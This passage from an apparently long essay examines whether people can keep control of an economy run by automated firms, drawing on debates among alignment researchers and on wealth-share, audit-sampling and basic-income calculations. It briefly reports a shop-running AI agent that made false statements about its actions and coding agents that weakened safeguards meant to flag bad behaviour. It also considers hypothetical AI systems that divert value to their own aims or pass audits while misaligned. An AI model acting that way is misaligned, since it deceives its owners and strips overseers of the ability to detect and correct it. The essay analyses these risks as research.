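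|---|---|---|
| Spending on human services as machine versions get cheaper | Its share rises, which suggests s is below 1 or incomes are rising | Its share falls |
| Hours of human service per person | They rise or hold steady | They fall while spending is kept up by higher prices |
| Younger and older buyers with similar incomes | They buy similar amounts of human service | The young buy much less and do not change as they age |
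| Laws that require a person | Governments extend them to new decisions | Governments grant more exemptions for software |
| Who pays for human services | Customers with many sources of income | A few rich households or a single government program |
| Suppliers of power, food, chips and credit | People can stop important decisions at most of them | People can stop them at only a few |

Recent figures are mixed and hard to interpret. American spending on live entertainment other than sports rose 20 percent from 2023 to 2025, to $60.4 billion, according to FRED, but part of the increase was inflation and part was probably recovery from the pandemic. CareerOneStop's *What's in demand* reports that health care accounted for more than 95 percent of new American jobs in 2025, which could reflect lasting demand for human care, an aging population, or weak hiring elsewhere. In September 2026 health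 care employers added 17,000 jobs, about half their average over the previous 12 months.

A more informative test would compare similar places where machine versions of a service arrive at different times. If a cheap AI tutor became available in one state a year before it reached a neighboring state, researchers could estimate s for tutoring from how much spending on human tutors fell as the price gap opened. The yearly survey that is needed to count conversions could also measure control over essential inputs if it covered utilities, food wholesalers, chipmakers and banks.

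## Whether people can keep control without overseeing firms

Even if fully automated firms supply most of the power, food, chips and credit, people might be able to control them without overseeing their work. An owner can tell a company what she wants and collect the profits without reviewing anything it does. A government can set rules for companies it doesn't run. If such control works, it matters much less whether overseen firms survive.

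### Christiano's reply to the production web

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, made this case in 2021 in the comments on Critch's production web post. He agreed that competition would favor firms that automate fully and trade with one another. But he argued that a firm whose AI systems serve its owners can do both and be as efficient as any rival. Competition pushes such a firm to produce efficiently, but it does not determine who gets the proceeds. Christiano asked Critch when the firm would start using its resources against its owners' interests, and why. If food and oxygen were running short, for example, the firm's AI systems would work as hard to secure them for its owners as they do to supply its factories with electricity.

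Christiano thought that an automated chief executive was already misaligned if it would drift once its board stopped checking on it. He compared it to someone who will keep your belongings unless you check on him every day.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that each board knowingly gives up a little more of it to keep pace. He noted that small flaws can matter because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This applies only if errors compound. If each step started from the result of the last and preserved 99.99 percent of what the owners wanted, about 37 percent would remain after 10,000 steps. If the errors were separate, such as one wasted purchase in every 10,000, the owners would lose about 0.01 percent however many purchases the system made.

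Another participant suggested that the two men had different check-ins in mind. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly off course. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. The difference also matters for competition, because most companies could spare a few days a year for a correction but could not afford repeated retraining.

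A firm can also faithfully raise its share price and still harm its shareholders. One reader gave the example of an investor whose company poisons the place where he lives, so that his shares gain value while he is worse off.

### The cost of consuming and the cost of slow decisions

Critch feared that firms whose only aim is to acquire more resources would outgrow firms that spend something on people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99 percent of their income and you reinvest 95 percent, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

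A simple version of the calculation gives a smaller loss. Suppose all wealth earns the same return and grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested. By the time other people's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, yours has grown by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,890,

so your share has fallen by about 31 percent. An initial $100,000 has become $689 million, and all along you have spent five times as large a part of your income as the others.

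This calculation measures the cost of consuming. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but his boards were at a disadvantage because people take time to make decisions. That delay can lower the return itself, and the same formula shows how quickly a lower return would shrink an owner's share.

| Your growth rate compared with other people's | Your wealth multiplies by | Your share falls by |
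|---|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 6,890 | 31% |
| 90% | 3,980 | 60% |
| 75% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 50% | 100 | 99% |

If an owner's companies grow half as fast because people must approve each step, she ends up a hundred times richer but with a hundredth of her original share. The owner in Christiano's calculation keeps her share only because she can leave her AI systems unsupervised. The calculation therefore gives reason to think that owners can look after people without falling far behind, but it doesn't show that they can also supervise AI systems that need it.

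Critch also described two countries that want to preserve human values. In one, a business culture focused only on efficiency spreads and makes the country more productive, so the other country copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why that culture would gain influence faster, since people who care about human welfare can invest too, but he and Critch did not settle the question.

### Shulman's few powerful governments

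Carl Shulman argued that governments could stop the process even if company boards could not. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion in 2021, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would know what was coming. Shulman thought these governments were few enough to reach an agreement, and rich enough to accept a large loss of efficiency and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries catch up before the great powers could stop them.

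Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would enter a race to the bottom this century, giving up control of their technology step by step until humanity dies out. He later added that each step could be too small to prompt leaders to meet about it. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advisers, though he thought they probably would not.

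If Shulman is right, people can restrain firms from outside without overseeing them from within. But a government can only enforce a ban on conduct it can detect. Shulman also relies on honest AI advice, so like Christiano he assumes that the most important systems are already faithful.

### Owners who never check in

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep serving people's interests. They expect those who resist replacing people to lose out to those who do not, and they expect the pressure to spread from companies to governments and culture. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens less, as oil-rich states already do. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, so a government that replaces them with machines also has less to fear. If it then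 supports everyone with payments, people depend on it more while having less influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues see laws requiring human oversight mostly as stopgaps, because the more such a law costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepted parts of this argument but not the conclusion that everyone would lose power. An owner who leaves her AI systems unsupervised can keep up with her rivals and still receive the income. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent. Human wages would disappear, so economic power would concentrate among capital owners. Davidson regards that as a real danger. But he guessed that a future in which all people lose power despite well-aligned AI was ten times less likely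 than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

On this view, a firm could dismiss its last reviewer without its owner losing anything she cares about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. In the same way, a client with a good lawyer can get the settlement she wants without reading every letter.

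The economist Tyler Cowen also expects people to own AI systems and thus control them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that many owners will set up their systems to act without their control because that is more efficient, and that owners who keep control will lose to those who give it up. Davidson and Mowshowitz describe much the same unsupervised firm but disagree about whether it still works for its owner. That depends on whether the AI keeps serving the owner when nobody checks it, whether the owner can find out if it stops, and whether anyone can make the firm hand over the money it owes them.

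### Whether AI systems stay faithful when nobody checks

Today's systems do not reliably meet Christiano's standard. The agent that ran Andon Labs' shop made false statements about its own actions, and two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior. People noticed these cases but may have missed others.

Davidson also tried to argue against his own view. In his scenario, AI systems do not seek power but have some aims of their own. People have to use these systems to keep up with competitors, even though the systems divert more than 99 percent of the value to those aims and leave people very little. Developers sell assistants that flatter their users, so few people hear how much they are losing. Davidson thought this story was coherent but unlikely on such a scale. He also doubted that half-aligned systems would last, because people could set millions of AI researchers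 to work on improving them.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that people might find the remedy but not use it if faithful systems performed much worse. Suppose a faithful system would earn an owner $100 a year, while another would earn $120 and divert $10 to its own ends. The owner would get $110 from the second system, so she may choose it even if she knows about the $10. Competition then works against trustworthy AI in the same way it works against human reviewers.

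An owner might even agree to such a bargain openly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that people own and AI systems run. It notes that the owner of a successful one might rationally offer its AI a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals.

AI systems can also be faithful to an institution rather than to the people nominally in charge of it. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit predicted that this would happen in companies and governments. Owners could cause it themselves. For example, a founder might order her company to reinvest every dollar forever, because that makes it grow fastest, and make the order irrevocable so that she can't change her mind later. No person would ever receive the company's income, even though the company was obeying her.

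### Whether owners can find out

Christiano himself doubted that customers would insist on faithful systems. He wrote that many would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job and passed the best audits people could understand. Profits are also a poor test of whether a system is faithful. An owner who receives $8 million cannot tell whether a faithful system would have earned her $10 million, and comparing her company with others won't help much if they all run the same software.

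Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will come to resemble a sandwich, with people setting the goals, machines doing the work, and a shrinking layer of people answering for the results. They argue that a fixed amount of human oversight keeps AI systems aligned only up to a point, after which the systems drift unless institutions make people better at observing and steering them. Unless prices reflect liability and there are shared ways to verify machines' work, they expect a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity grows explosively but people have little control.

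However, owners can check a firm without slowing it down. Auditors could read a random sample of past decisions while the firm keeps working. If 1 percent of a system's decisions involved misuse, and auditors always recognized it, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. At the $60 per review assumed earlier, that would cost $18,000. If only 1 decision in 10,000 involved misuse, the same chance of finding a case would take about 30,000 reviews and cost $1.8 million, which a large company could easily afford.

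The weakness is that auditors may not recognize misuse. An auditor who has never negotiated a freight contract may not see that a system favored one trucker for no good reason. Auditors could ask another AI system for help, but then they would need a way to check that system too.

### Whether ownership stays enforceable

Kulveit replied to Davidson that a share certificate is worth something because courts and police will act on it, and that people can own income in name but have little say over it. Britain's tax authority, for instance, still collects revenue in the king's name. Davidson answered that owners already depend completely on the state. Another reply was that the stakes will be higher, since people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy they would have nothing to fall back on.

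The comparison with English kings is weaker than it seems because, as a reader pointed out, the kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs learned to give way. Owners of capital might fight just as hard, and they would probably notice the danger in time to do so.

In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in January 2026, David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed instead to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As a modern parallel, he said that ordinary investors could not buy shares in companies such as Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but only after years of growth that enriched earlier investors. These examples show how owners of old assets can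 fall behind, but they do not show owners losing what they already have.

Duvenaud argued that longer-term pressures could leave people without even a small income. AI systems might gain legal personhood and property rights, since they could be more productive and more persuasive than people. If land or energy eventually ran short, using an acre to support one family might seem selfish and wasteful. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the Earth is a negligible part of the solar system's resources, so machines could leave people a large part of it while giving up very little. Duvenaud asked who could make such a promise on behalf of everyone. Without a single government to protect the forest next to a city, he argued, each new neighbor has a reason to take a little more. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small income forever.

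*How to Count AIs* responds to the worry about AI-run companies by arguing that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote has force only if someone carries out the result. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once people have no leverage, enforcing the laws that protect them depends on either another AI, which has to care about people, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, the same problem applies to the people who control it, because everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

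That second case matters even if owners keep everything they own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that nearly all income will eventually go to capital, so who has money will depend on who owns capital. A government could tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income, but the owners would have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Suppose the payments start at 20 percent of capital income and grow by 5 percent a year while capital income grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, people receive more than four times as much as they did at the start, but only about 5 percent of capital income. Davidson suggested giving everyone a one-time payment that they must invest, and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, though they would still need courts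 to protect it.

Davidson's owner can therefore run her company without people, but she still needs someone trustworthy in the courts, the police and the army. While people still fill those posts, they can enforce her rights against a firm that stops paying her. This gives governments a reason to settle who owns what before they automate enforcement, and to automate it later than companies automate their management.

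### What overseen firms could still add

To audit an automated firm, regulate it or take over its work, some people must understand that work, and people mostly learn work by doing it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills for a task as soon as they think machines will take it over, which may be years before machines can do it. Overseen firms give people that practice. For example, an auditor who has spent ten years approving freight contracts is more likely to spot a bad one.

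Overseen firms can also give regulators information about an industry that doesn't come from the automated firms. A regulator who suspects automated water companies of overcharging needs to know what it costs to treat water. If all the automated companies rent the same software, their figures may agree and still be wrong. Engineers at an overseen company could supply an independent figure.

These benefits depend on people using their own judgment. An overseen firm whose managers repeat what an AI assistant tells them would provide neither practice nor independent knowledge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well than work by people alone, important parts of the economy could drift away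 from human values while people still hold the jobs.

Overseen firms kept as a fallback would expand slowly. Suppose they do 5 percent of an industry's work, and each experienced manager can train four more people in a year. They would have enough managers for 25 percent of the industry after one year and for all of it after two. Customers could wait two years for new office furniture but not for electricity, so the industries that most need a fallback would have to keep many more experienced people on hand.

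A water company earns nothing by being ready to replace its rivals, so competition will not produce that readiness. A government could require it. If one water plant in twenty had to operate under human management, and that made its water 20 percent more expensive, the average bill would rise by 1 percent.
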